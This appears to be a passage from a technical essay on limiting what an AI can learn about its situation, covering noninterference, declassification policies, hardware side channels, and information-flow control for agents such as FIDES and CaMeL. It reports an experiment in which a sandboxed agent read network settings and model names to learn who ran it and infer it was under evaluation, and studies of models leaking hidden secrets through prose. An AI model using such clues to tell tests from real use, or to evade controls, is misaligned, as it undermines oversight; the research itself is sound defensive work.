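A comment by the *Side-channels* author estimates how often this would happen, using fault rates for supercomputer memory of 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults during training is therefore between 0.0002 (0.2 × 1 million ÷ 1 billion) and 0.06 (20 × 3 million ÷ 1 billion). The comment concludes that an AI in training would probably get no information by this route.

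Present-day training runs are much larger. If a run uses 50,000 processors for 50 days, or 60 million processor-hours, the expected number of faults rises to between 0.012 and 1.2. The units may also be wrong, because studies of supercomputer memory often count each memory chip as a device, whereas figures for training count processors, which can contain dozens of chips. With 40 chips per processor, the range becomes 0.48 to 48.

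These sums include only memory faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a large AI system. It reports that the memory in the system's graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, was over 30 times more reliable than their other hardware. Developers of a large run should therefore expect some faults.

Most faults never reach the AI. In *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, Ferreira, Levy and colleagues counted almost 4.4 million corrected memory errors over about eight months on Astra, a supercomputer with 2,592 nodes (separate computers joined together), or about seven errors per node per day. They distinguish a fault, such as a bit stuck at one value, from the errors it causes, and found one fault that caused more than 91,000 errors. Astra's memory can correct one wrong bit in a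 group and detect two. If the hardware detects an error it can't correct, developers can discard the affected work and restart from a saved copy. Only undetected errors change what the AI computes without anyone noticing, and Ferreira and colleagues did not study those.

An undetected error would, strictly speaking, violate noninterference, but it would give the AI negligible information. Cosmic rays cause more faults at high altitude, so an AI that could recognise and count a large number of such faults might estimate its altitude. A few random bit flips would not be enough for that, and would contain nothing about viruses or people.

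Rowhammer is different because the program causes the faults itself and can repeat them. It is a greater concern for an AI that writes and runs its own code than for one that only does a fixed sequence of arithmetic.

### An agent that can look around

An AI that can open files and run commands gets new inputs with every action, and its developers may not have examined them all. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes a 2026 experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox and told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the agent had no access to outside networks except through internal connections to language models.

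| What the agent learned | Where it found the evidence |
|---|---|
| The organisation's name | Web addresses in network settings and security certificates |
| An operator's full name | A username in the sandbox's network settings |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version labels |
| How the sandbox passed requests to language models | The agent's own configuration files |
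| A timeline of AISI's research | The names of more than a thousand specially trained models |

The agent read ordinary text that people had written to keep their systems organised, and did not need to measure delays or exploit faults. It got the list of model names from a single request and worked out the order of AISI's research themes from that list. It also used what it already knew about AISI's work to conclude that it was in an evaluation.

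Determinism does not help with this problem, because a fully deterministic agent that reads a certificate with AISI's name on it will still learn the name. To satisfy noninterference, developers would have to replace every such trace with something that would be the same no matter who ran the sandbox.

Removing the traces altogether can leave an unusually empty environment, which AISI warns may itself suggest a test. Noninterference requires only that the environment look the same in each of the worlds the AI must not be able to tell apart, so the environment need not be empty. To hide whether the agent is in a test, developers would have to give it the same files, names and connections in tests and in real use. That is difficult when the real work involves live websites and other people's software.

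### Why a useful query breaks the rule

Developers can come close to noninterference in the machine because the machine's surroundings are irrelevant to the task. Noninterference is harder to achieve for queries, because operators usually send them in particular circumstances and want answers that suit those circumstances.

Suppose two world states agree on everything the AI is permitted to learn, but no answer is acceptable in both. Under noninterference, the AI has the same view in both states, so it gives each possible answer with the same probability in each. Since no answer is acceptable in both, its chances of success in the two states add up to at most 1, and in at least one state it succeeds at most half the time. If there are *n* such states and no two share an acceptable answer, its chance of success is at most 1/*n* in at least one of them. An AI that reliably gives acceptable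 answers in all of them must therefore have a view that depends on the hidden facts.

In the depot example, there are 19,958,400 different round trips through the 12 numbered depots, ignoring starting point and direction. Any of them could be the single shortest, because the depots might lie in that order around a circle. If the AI is allowed to learn nothing about the depots' positions, then for at least one of these arrangements it has at most a 1 in 19,958,400 chance of finding the shortest trip, which is no better than guessing at random.

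The proof allows an exception when one answer works in every world. The operator could ask the AI for a program that finds the shortest round trip through any 12 places, then use a separate computer to run it on the real distances, so the AI would never see them. But if the operator asks for the program only because the firm has a routing problem, the request and its timing still depend on the world.

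To remove that dependence, developers can write a list of tasks in advance and send them in a fixed order at fixed times, whatever happens. The tasks are then part of the system's starting state, like the axioms given to the theorem-finding agent of Ota and colleagues. Operators can read whichever answers they need, because information may flow freely from the AI to them. The list may reveal something about the developers who wrote it, so they have to treat its contents as part of what the AI already knows.

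This creates a lot of extra work. If an operator needs one of 1,000 possible tasks and wants to hide which, the AI has to do all 1,000. For the depot task, a list of every possible set of 66 distances would be far too long to send. The operator can't add an urgent, unforeseen problem or stop the list early because an answer was good enough. They also can't report a mistake and ask for a correction, unless the same follow-up was going to be sent anyway. A fixed list suits general work, such as proving theorems or writing widely useful software, much better than a particular firm's problems.

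For most other work, the operator has to let some information through by declassification, a specified exception to the rule. If the exception covers the 66 distances, they become part of *p*(*w*), and noninterference still applies to everything else in the request. Two firms with the same distances would have to send identical requests, with the same wording, depot order and arrival time, even if one delivered medicines and the other weapons.

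## Deciding what a task description may reveal

Noninterference also rules out many ordinary programs. A login page must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so a visitor learns even from a failed attempt that what they typed is not the password. A program that publishes a firm's average salary reveals something about the salaries. Such programs need declassification too.

Exceptions are hard to keep narrow. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a rule that lets a shop log four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. If the rule doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number, a kind of abuse researchers call laundering.

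### Four questions for the operator

Sabelfeld and Sands classified the existing definitions of safe release by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. An operator can ask these four questions about a task description.

The *what* dimension specifies which information the description may depend on. In the depot example, that might be the distances, but not the names, the cargo or the client. The specification has to be exact, because "roughly where the depots are" could mean anything from a rounded distance to a street address. It can also limit the quantity of information, for example to four digits.

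In one well-known scheme, each piece of data carries a label naming its owner, and only the owner may release it. The operator's organisation can likewise name the person who approves each release. The AI should have no say in what is released, although it may gain some influence by asking for clarification. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can influence releases learns no more than one who only watches.

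A common design controls *where* information gets through by letting secret information reach the public side only through a component called a declassifier. For the operator, this means that a single program handles everything the AI receives, including error messages and file names.

A policy can specify when information may be released. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) uses the example of a sealed bid, which must stay secret until the bidding ends. Similarly, an operator could withhold the real distances until the AI's method has worked on invented ones.

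Permission to release information can also end, but this only helps if the observer can forget. In *To Secure a Flow*, Ahmadian (2025) distinguishes observers who remember everything, observers with limited memory, and observers who forget what they saw when the policy changes. People rarely forget on request, but an operator can make an AI forget by deleting its conversation and restarting it from a saved copy, as long as nobody has trained it on the conversation in the meantime.

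*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents in which one approval can settle all four questions. Some recipients can receive sensitive data only through a one-time release, which specifies the exact content and recipient, requires a person's approval, and expires at a deadline. The data keeps its secret label afterwards, so sending it again requires a new approval. The system controls what an agent sends out, but an operator could use the same kind of permit to control what a knowledge-restricted AI takes in. Zhang does not claim that the system satisfies noninterference.

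### Listing the exceptions

Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* defines precisely what a program may release. The policy is a list of expressions, called escape hatches, whose values can be calculated from the secret data. A program satisfies delimited release if any two starting states that agree on the public data and on every listed expression lead to the same public results.

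For a knowledge-restricted AI, let *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>* be the listed facts, and suppose that the AI may learn nothing else. Delimited release then requires, for any two world states *w* and *w′*,

*V*(*w*) = *V*(*w′*) whenever *e<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) = *e<sub>i</sub>*(*w′*) for every *i*.

This is noninterference with the permitted facts *p*(*w*) written out as a list.

Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate the definition with average salaries. Suppose a firm has two employees, Ann and Bo, and the only expression listed for release is their average salary. In one world Ann earns 2,000 a month and Bo earns 3,000, and in another their salaries are swapped. The average is 2,500 in both worlds, so the published result must be the same in both.

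Now suppose the program first overwrites Bo's salary with Ann's and then publishes the "average". It publishes 2,000 in one world and 3,000 in the other, which reveals Ann's salary. The program applies the approved formula but violates delimited release, because the policy refers to the original salaries. For the same reason, a clerk can't hide a customer list in the depot request by encoding it as distances, even though the table would have the approved format.

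Delimited release can't express a choice between releases, because it treats every listed fact as public. An operator might be willing to reveal either the depots' countries or the exact distances, but not both, since together they would narrow down the locations. Ahmadian develops policies that allow such choices for databases. In one example, a lawyer at a firm with two rival clients may see either client's files, but then loses access to the other's.

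The AI may also deduce whatever follows from a listed fact, as it may under noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a policy lists a scrambled version of a secret, and no two secrets scramble to the same result, then the definition allows a program to publish the secret itself, however hard the unscrambling would be. An operator who lists the distances may therefore have also permitted the AI to learn the depots' locations.

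A list also doesn't show how much a release gives away. In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) considers a policy that reveals whether a password guess was right, for fewer than ten guesses. This is reasonable if there are billions of possible passwords but useless if there are only a few. The policy's wording is the same in both cases, so the operator has to estimate separately how much it gives away.

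### Three policies for the depots

The operator of the air-freight firm could list the depots' names and the distances, the distances alone, or the distances rounded to the nearest 100 km.

| Listed facts | What the AI may learn, on paper | Most that the route can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Names and distances | The names, the distances and whatever follows from them, such as countries, languages and climate | Nothing |
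| Distances only | The 66 distances and whatever follows from them | Nothing |
| Distances rounded to 100 km | The 66 rounded distances and whatever follows from them | 1,200 km |

An AI that has the exact distances between 12 depots can find the shortest round trip through them without knowing their names, so the operator should leave the names out.

Rounding the distances reveals less to the AI but can lead it to choose a longer trip. Rounding changes each distance by at most 50 km, and a round trip has 12 legs, so the trip the AI chooses can look up to 600 km shorter than it is, and the best trip can look up to 600 km longer. The AI's choice can therefore be up to 1,200 km longer than the best trip, or 10 percent if the best trip is 12,000 km long.

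The loss is smaller if the two trips share legs, because the rounding error on a shared leg affects both equally. If they differ in only two legs, the AI's choice is at most 200 km too long. But if all the depots are less than 50 km from each other, every distance rounds to zero and the AI can only guess. So the operator has to fit the rounding to the scale of the problem, and that choice reveals the scale.

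All three policies forbid the request from depending on the cargo, the client or the season. This rules out even numbering the depots alphabetically, because two firms with identically spaced depots could then send different tables if their towns had different names, so the table would reveal something about the names. Numbering the depots at random solves this, because every ordering is then equally likely for both firms.

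The policy also covers later messages. If the operator has released only rounded distances, they can't tell the AI the true length of the route it proposed, because that depends on the exact distances. They could report the length calculated from the rounded distances, because the AI can already calculate that itself.

### Tying new knowledge to declared releases

Delimited release restricts which facts a program may release, but not where in the program it may release them. Sabelfeld and Sands note that a listed fact may get out even if the statement meant to release it never runs. So an operator who lists the distances for one approved message also permits them in a log file that the AI can read.

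In *Gradual Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007) track what an observer knows after each event, representing that knowledge as the set of secrets that are still possible. For example, an observer who learns that two secret numbers add up to 10 can rule out every pair with a different sum. The set can shrink as the observer sees more, but it never grows, because this observer forgets nothing.

Let *K<sub>i</sub>* be the set of world states that the AI can't yet rule out after its *i*-th observation. Gradual release requires that

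*K<sub>i</sub>* = *K*<sub>*i*−1</sub> unless observation *i* is a declared release.

Suppose an operator sends a table of zeros through the approved program and then emails the real distances to the AI. Delimited release allows this because the distances are on the list of what may be released. Gradual release forbids it because the AI learns the distances from the email, not from the declared release.

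The decision to make a release can also reveal information. Suppose the firm asks for a new route only when a storm has closed the usual one. The operator has declared the release of the distances, but on a day without a request, the AI could infer that there was no storm. Askarov and Sabelfeld's definition rules out such programs. The program becomes acceptable if it first declares the fact the decision depends on, which here means always telling the AI whether there is a storm. An operator who doesn't want to reveal the weather has to send requests on a fixed schedule.

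Gradual release alone does not limit how much a declared release reveals. Askarov and Sabelfeld suggest adding a list of expressions, so that each release reveals only what its own expression allows. Their paper *Localized Delimited Release* combines the two approaches.

Naumann states a more general condition of this kind. Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the set of world states that agree with the real one on everything the policy has released by step *i*. Leaving out some technical detail, the condition is

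*K<sub>i</sub>* ⊇ *K*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *R<sub>i</sub>*.

If the AI considered a world possible before the message, and the released facts don't rule it out, the AI must still consider it possible afterwards. Naumann's paper corrects a 2018 version whose main proof was flawed, and a computer has checked the new proof. The check also exposed errors in the definitions, which suggests that even specialists find it hard to say exactly what a release policy means.

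Naumann's condition allows the observer to learn that another visible event is coming, because preventing this kind of leak can be burdensome. The arrival of a query may reveal a storm or an emergency, so an operator who relies on the condition would have to control the timing of queries separately.

A policy about timing also has to hold at every moment, not only at the end. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that declares the release of a secret's last two bits and then outputs the last one. If the program outputs the bit before the declaration, its complete log still satisfies the policy. *Violet* therefore applies the same test to the log after each step, and the reordered program fails. Similarly, an operator who sends the distances at noon and gets approval at one o'clock has broken the rule, even if the records at the end of the day contain both.

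### When the author knows the secret

A program can copy 66 numbers without adding anything, but most task descriptions also contain prose, which a person or a language model has to write. A writer who knows the whole situation can leave out the secret parts, but knowing the secret can still affect how they word the rest.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested how well language models can write without revealing something they know. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "lighthouse", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model, usually another copy of the first, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Most models completed 420 trials, with each pair of stories shown in both orders.

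None of the stories contained its secret word, but the reader still picked the right story 64 to 79 percent of the time for five of the seven leading models tested. When its secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word with no list of candidates, and it succeeded for 14 of Opus's 30 stories.

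Holtzman and West also compared models of different sizes within two families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, and a Gemma model with 4 billion showed marginal leakage, at 59 percent. Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion all reached 83 to 84 percent. The suggested explanation is that larger models attend to the secret for longer and write more varied stories, so a slight influence can decide between two equally good ideas.

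A small model may still be an unsafe author. If the small models also read their own stories, as was usual in the study, they may have missed clues to the secrets rather than avoided writing them. Stronger readers can find more. For example, Opus matched another model's stories to their secrets 87 percent of the time, while that model matched its own only 78 percent of the time.

Stronger instructions to hide the secret changed the leak but didn't stop it. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret, the reader's score fell below chance (50 percent) for every leading model, and significantly so for all but one. It was 25 percent for Opus and 9 percent for GPT-5.4. Scores that far below chance are still informative, because a reader who reversed every answer would be right 75 percent of the time for Opus and 91 percent for GPT-5.4.

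The models avoided the secret in a recognisable way. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing furniture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when told to hide its word, but when the word was "lighthouse", it chose a hospital waiting room. The stronger instruction did help against a reader who had to name the word without a list of candidates, and correct answers fell from 45 in 210 stories to 2.

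The experiment used single words and open-ended fiction, which gives an author a lot of freedom. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because some models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. With five-paragraph essays, only one of the five models tested scored well above chance. A technical task description may therefore leak less than a story. The reader in the main test also knew which word to look for, whereas a knowledge-restricted AI may have no concept of a lighthouse. The study did not test human authors, who may be better or worse at keeping a secret out of their writing.

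The results are still a strong reason not to rely on an author who knows the secret to sanitise tasks. A search for forbidden words would not have caught any of these stories. Suppose an operator knows that the air-freight firm delivers vaccines and disguises the task as one about furniture. Another operator, whose firm delivers furniture, might choose a story about flowers. If the two firms have the same distances, delimited release requires the AI to see the same text in both cases, or at least each possible text with the same probability. These cover stories violate that requirement because the choice of story depends on the cargo, even though neither text mentions the real cargo.

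### An author who never saw it

The remedy is to give the writing to someone who doesn't know the secret. Suppose the author sees only the listed facts *e*(*w*) and may also make random choices *r* that have nothing to do with the world. Whatever the author writes is then some function of the two:

*text* = *f*(*e*(*w*), *r*).

If the author knows only the listed facts about the world, any two world states that agree on those facts give every possible text the same probability. This holds even if the author is careless, long-winded or trying to reveal the secret. Even a careful author who knows more can't guarantee it.

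In the depot example, a program could read the distances from the firm's records and enter them in a form with 66 boxes that each accept only a whole number below 4,096. Someone who has seen only the form then writes the request. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses similarly narrow fields, but to stop untrusted text from steering an AI agent's actions. A model may propose a value such as a time interval or a choice from a short list, but trusted code must check it and put it in standard form, and free-form explanations don't qualify.

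The informed person also has to stay out of the later steps. If they read the author's drafts and send some back, their choices depend on the secret, so the text that reaches the AI may depend on it too. Answering the author's questions can cause the same problem, unless the answers are on the list. Anyone who checks the drafts should know only what the author knows.

This works for particular facts, such as who the client is or what the aircraft carry. It is much harder for general facts, because every human author knows about people, countries and the weather. If the AI is not supposed to know about those, the ideal author is another AI that doesn't know about them either. Luo and colleagues came close to this when they had TypewriterLM write most of its own training questions.

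A simpler option is to write the wording once, before any particular task comes up, and use it unchanged for every firm. Like a fixed list of tasks, this text belongs in the record of what the AI already knows. Requests from different firms then differ only in the numbers in the boxes.

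## Enforcing flow rules around a language model

A fixed form works when the AI needs the same few facts every time. But an AI agent on a longer job requests information as it works by calling tools (programs that read mail, search files or make bookings), and every result adds to what it knows. An operator can't review each result by hand, so software has to apply the release policy while the agent runs.

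The usual method is to track security labels and work out a new one for anything made from labelled data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read a document. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

In an ordinary program, the tracker can identify which variables each line uses. A language model computes each new token from all the earlier tokens in its context, and any of them may have affected the result. A cautious tracker therefore gives every output the strictest label of any input. If the context contains one confidential email and fifty public web pages, the next answer is labeled confidential, and because that answer joins the context, so is every later answer. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this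 taint explosion.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating the flows inside a model as an unsolved research problem and recommends enforcing the rules outside it. This approach treats the model like an untrusted app on a phone. A separate program, the reference monitor, checks every request the model makes and ensures that the reply contains nothing the model isn't allowed to see. This suits a knowledge-restricted AI well, because the monitor can block a fact before the AI reads it.

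### Planning without reading

A model can often organise work on data it never sees. The programmer Simon Willison proposed such a design in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. Ordinary software stores the results and gives the planner only a reference to each, such as `emails_0`. When the planner uses that reference in a later call, the software substitutes the content. A second, quarantined model can read the content but can't call tools, and the software stores its answers too.

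Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES on this design. Asked to send a colleague a summary of the three latest emails, its planner makes three calls, simplified here:

```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to=colleague, message=summary)
```

These calls are right whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it no matter what the store contains. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email asks for one is data dependent, because the planner has to find out whether any email does.

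FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer with a single yes or no. The planner then reads the answer, learning at most one bit per question. FIDES records the type of each answer next to its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a short list, where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the test tasks needed it.

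Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a related system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner turns the request into a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks those records before each tool call. The planner receives none of these values, but if the program fails, it gets a censored error message and tries again.

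*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even restricted Python has features, such as jumping to another part of the program after an error, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a small language of this kind, with six types of step, and calls the planner only once per request. The planner does not receive results, error messages or the checker's verdict. A later request can reuse stored results, but the planner sees only a description of each.

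### The cost in finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, and sorted the tasks by how much the planner has to read. The table shows GPT-4o's completion rates when nobody is attacking the system.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need only references | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Tasks that also need a quarantined reader | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
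| Tasks where the planner must learn something | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Completed by a planner that reads everything, no flow rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Completed by a planner with references only, no flow rules | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Completed by FIDES, flow rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The first three rows are the more lasting result because they describe the tasks rather than the model. In the office and travel settings, a planner could in principle complete at least nine in ten tasks without reading any hidden content, as long as another model could read it. In banking and Slack, it could complete just over half. GPT-4o often fell short of these levels because it confused references or failed to use the quarantined reader. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

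Performance falls by a similar amount in other systems when their rules are on. Girrens and Wang report a fall from 53 to 29 percent on AgentDojo. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs on the banking tasks with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

Most of this loss comes from rules that stop untrusted text from influencing sensitive actions such as payments. An operator who only wants to keep information from the planner doesn't need those rules, so the row for references only is a better guide to the loss they should expect.

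### Following influence through the model

Another way to limit taint explosion is to keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced an answer, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. If a model has read ten documents, one of them secret, their method looks for a smaller set that produces a similar answer. The model then answers again from that set alone, and if the secret document isn't in it, the new answer doesn't get the secret label. In tests with an AI agent, the method did better in more than 85 percent of cases than asking a model to predict the right label.

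Štorek and colleagues measure how much an input mattered, rather than only whether it did. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Their method, GIF, considers small random changes to the numbers for one stretch of text, such as a sentence, and estimates how much the model's next token would reveal about those changes.

Let *U* be the random change, with variance *τ* in each number, and let *Y* be the next token. The exact quantity is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is too expensive to compute for a large model. GIF uses a simpler score,

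*G*(*τ*) = ½ log det(**1** + *τM*),

where **1** is the identity matrix and the matrix *M* describes how strongly a change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. Štorek and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ *G*(*τ*) + *o*(*τ*) as *τ* approaches zero,

where *o*(*τ*) is an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. They call this property local soundness. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes, and it covers one prompt, one stretch of text and one output token at a time.

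Local soundness doesn't cover replacing one fact with another, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a secret stayed secret. Suppose a model answers "van" for distances under 1,000 km and "plane" for longer ones. At 500 km, a tiny change in distance doesn't affect the answer, so the score is close to zero, but the answer still reveals that the distance is under 1,000 km.

GIF works well as a detector. Štorek and colleagues used it to find the private or malicious text behind an agent's actions. It did 11 percent better than GPT-5.5 on a standard measure of ranking quality, at about a ninth of the cost. In one example, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that mentioned a neighbour's name but not the home address, and GIF gave the address a score of zero.

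That score is reassuring if the observer is someone reading the comment, but not if the observer is the model, which has read the address and can use it in its next answer. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has the same limit, as does any label attached to text after the model has read it, because the label can only control where the text goes next.

Both methods could still help one step earlier, when a well-informed model writes a task description for a knowledge-restricted AI. Holtzman and West found that such models give away secrets they were told to hide, and GIF might flag some of these leaks. Having the model write the description again without the secret document is close to using a model that never saw it, except that the first attempt, which the secret may have influenced, helps decide which documents the model gets the second time.

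### A theorem for programs that call a model

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in a small language called LLMbda. A program can send a model a message, run the reply as code, start a side conversation from a copy of the current one, or clear the conversation. Every value and every conversation carries a label.

The LLMbda paper argues for a proof because flow tracking is easy to get wrong, and gives two examples from CaMeL. When a branch that depends on a secret changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the branch doesn't run, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. CaMeL also runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can repeat the attempts can extract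 the whole secret. LLMbda prevents the first leak by stopping any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a secret branch. It prevents the second by putting the retry loop inside the language, where the same rules apply.

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only values up to a certain label. Take two starting states that look the same to this observer, and let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the program ends with visible result *q* from each. These may add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or a label check may stop it. The theorem guarantees a third set of numbers *ω*(*q*) such that, for every *q*,

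*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*), with the *ω*(*q*) adding up to at most 1.

If the program always finishes, all three must be equal, which is the probabilistic form of noninterference. If it sometimes fails to finish, the results from the two states can differ by a limited amount. For example, suppose the program fails to finish a tenth of the time from either state. It could answer "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.4 from one state, and the reverse from the other, because *ω* can then be 0.5 for both answers. In general, the statistical distance between the two sets of results (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average probability of not finishing.

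The proof assumes the model's reply depends only on the conversation and chance, but it allows the reply to be anything, including hostile code. Someone also has to label the data correctly. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas real tools are outside it. The theorem compares only final results, so it doesn't cover how long a program takes.

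The observer in this theorem is someone who sees the program's public results. A program may send secrets to the model as long as the conversation then gets a secret label. To keep information about the world from a knowledge-restricted AI, a developer would have to give the AI's conversation a public label and make the program block any data with a stricter label from entering it. The theorem would then cover what the AI reads, except for what it could learn from the program stopping.

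Garby and colleagues also built Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, with a feature that suits a knowledge-restricted AI. The model writes and corrects its plan in an artificial practice world, and only the finished plan runs on the real accounts, so errors during practice reveal nothing about the real data. With GPT-5.2 and flow rules on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Part of this advantage comes from letting Randori's plans mark some untrusted data as trusted.

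### What a planner can learn from references

Hiding content behind references works when the model is the observer, because the content never enters its context. But the systems built so far still give the planner a lot of information, because their designers had no reason to withhold it. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are public and that no adversary sees what goes into the model. Their instructions to the planner begin with the user's name, Emma Johnson, and her employer, Blue Sparrow Tech.

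The installed tools also reveal facts about the world, because a planner with a tool for booking hotels can tell that hotels exist. Girrens and Wang offer a mode that hides the tools from the planner. The system works out from the request which abilities the plan will need, and matches them to real tools after the planner has finished. Many plans in this mode fail because the system finds no match.

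References also reveal the structure of the data. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks FIDES's simpler, references-only planner to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner can't read the channel names or any of the messages, but it gets a separate reference for each message. It gets an empty list for one channel and correctly adds Alice there. In another task, the planner has to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing what any bank payment was for. Only one payment is dated 1 January, so it guesses that one.

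FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, allows this kind of inference. It stops a program from copying secrets into public outputs, but it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the steps the program takes. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for their agents.

### A delivery schedule planned by reference

Suppose the air-freight firm asks an AI to assign tonight's 20 parcel orders to three vans. The addresses, weights and contents stay in the store. The AI calls `list_orders` and receives 20 references, each of type "order". It then calls `load(van, order)`, which returns OK if the order fits and FULL if it doesn't. For each order, the AI tries the first van, then the second, then the third.

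The AI never reads an address or a weight, but it still learns several things:

| What the AI sees | What it can infer | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 references | How busy the firm is tonight | Always list 64, with empty orders as padding |
| The words "order" and "van" | That the firm delivers goods by road | Use neutral names, such as "item" and "box" |
| OK and FULL | Which orders are heavy or bulky | Return no codes |
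| The time each reply takes | How much work the tool had to do | Reply after a fixed delay |
| The request | That there are deliveries tonight | Send a request every night |

If the AI thought every number of orders from 1 to 64 equally likely, learning the number gives it 6 bits. The codes can reveal more. Each order ends up in one of the three vans or in none, and these four possible outcomes give at most 2 bits per order. The codes for 20 orders can therefore carry up to 40 bits, enough in principle to distinguish about a trillion situations.

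The operator can avoid most of this by asking for a program, as with the round trip through the depots:

```
for order in orders:
    put order in the first van with room
```

An interpreter runs the program on the real orders and gives the schedule to the dispatcher. The program can be much more elaborate than this one and compare thousands of arrangements, because none of its results go back to the AI. If the request is also the same every night, noninterference holds for the orders.

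The AI then can't find out that an order didn't fit in any van, so the program needs a fallback or the dispatcher has to deal with it. If the operator wants the AI to improve the program over time, the policy could release whether every order fitted, which gives the AI at most one bit a night.

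## Counting the bits in a query

An operator who lets through one bit a night, or ten bits a task, needs to know how much that could help the AI. Noninterference only distinguishes a leak from no leak. Quantitative information flow, a branch of information-flow security, measures the size of a leak and puts an upper bound on what an observer can do with it.

### Queries as channels

The theory describes a query as a channel, a table with a row for each world state and a column for each view the AI might get. Each entry is the probability of that view in that world state, so every row sums to 1. Let *W* be the world state and *Q* the AI's view of one query, including its arrival time and anything else the AI can observe.

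Suppose the AI knows that the air-freight firm delivers either vaccines or furniture and thinks both equally likely. The operator marks each request "urgent" or "routine" with these probabilities:

| World state | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| The firm delivers vaccines | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The firm delivers furniture | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If the two rows were identical, the mark would reveal nothing, which is the probabilistic form of noninterference. If every row had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the world state would determine the view, and the channel would be deterministic.

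The oldest measure of a leak uses Shannon entropy, the average number of bits an observer gains by learning the world state:

*H*(*W*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w*) log₂(1/P(*w*)).

Shannon leakage is the entropy before the query minus the average entropy that remains after it:

*I*(*W*; *Q*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *Q*).

Shannon leakage is the mutual information that must be zero under noninterference. In the example, the AI starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.81 bits left on average after seeing the mark, so the leakage is about 0.19 bits. For a deterministic channel, the leakage is *H*(*Q*), the entropy of the view.

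Another measure is the AI's chance of naming the right world state in one guess. Before the query, its best guess is the likeliest state. Afterwards, it can make a different best guess for each view:

*S*(*W*) = max<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w*) and *S*(*W* | *Q*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w*) P(*q* | *w*).

Here the chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the min-entropy leakage, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old one, is about 0.58 bits.

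### Two programs that leak about the same

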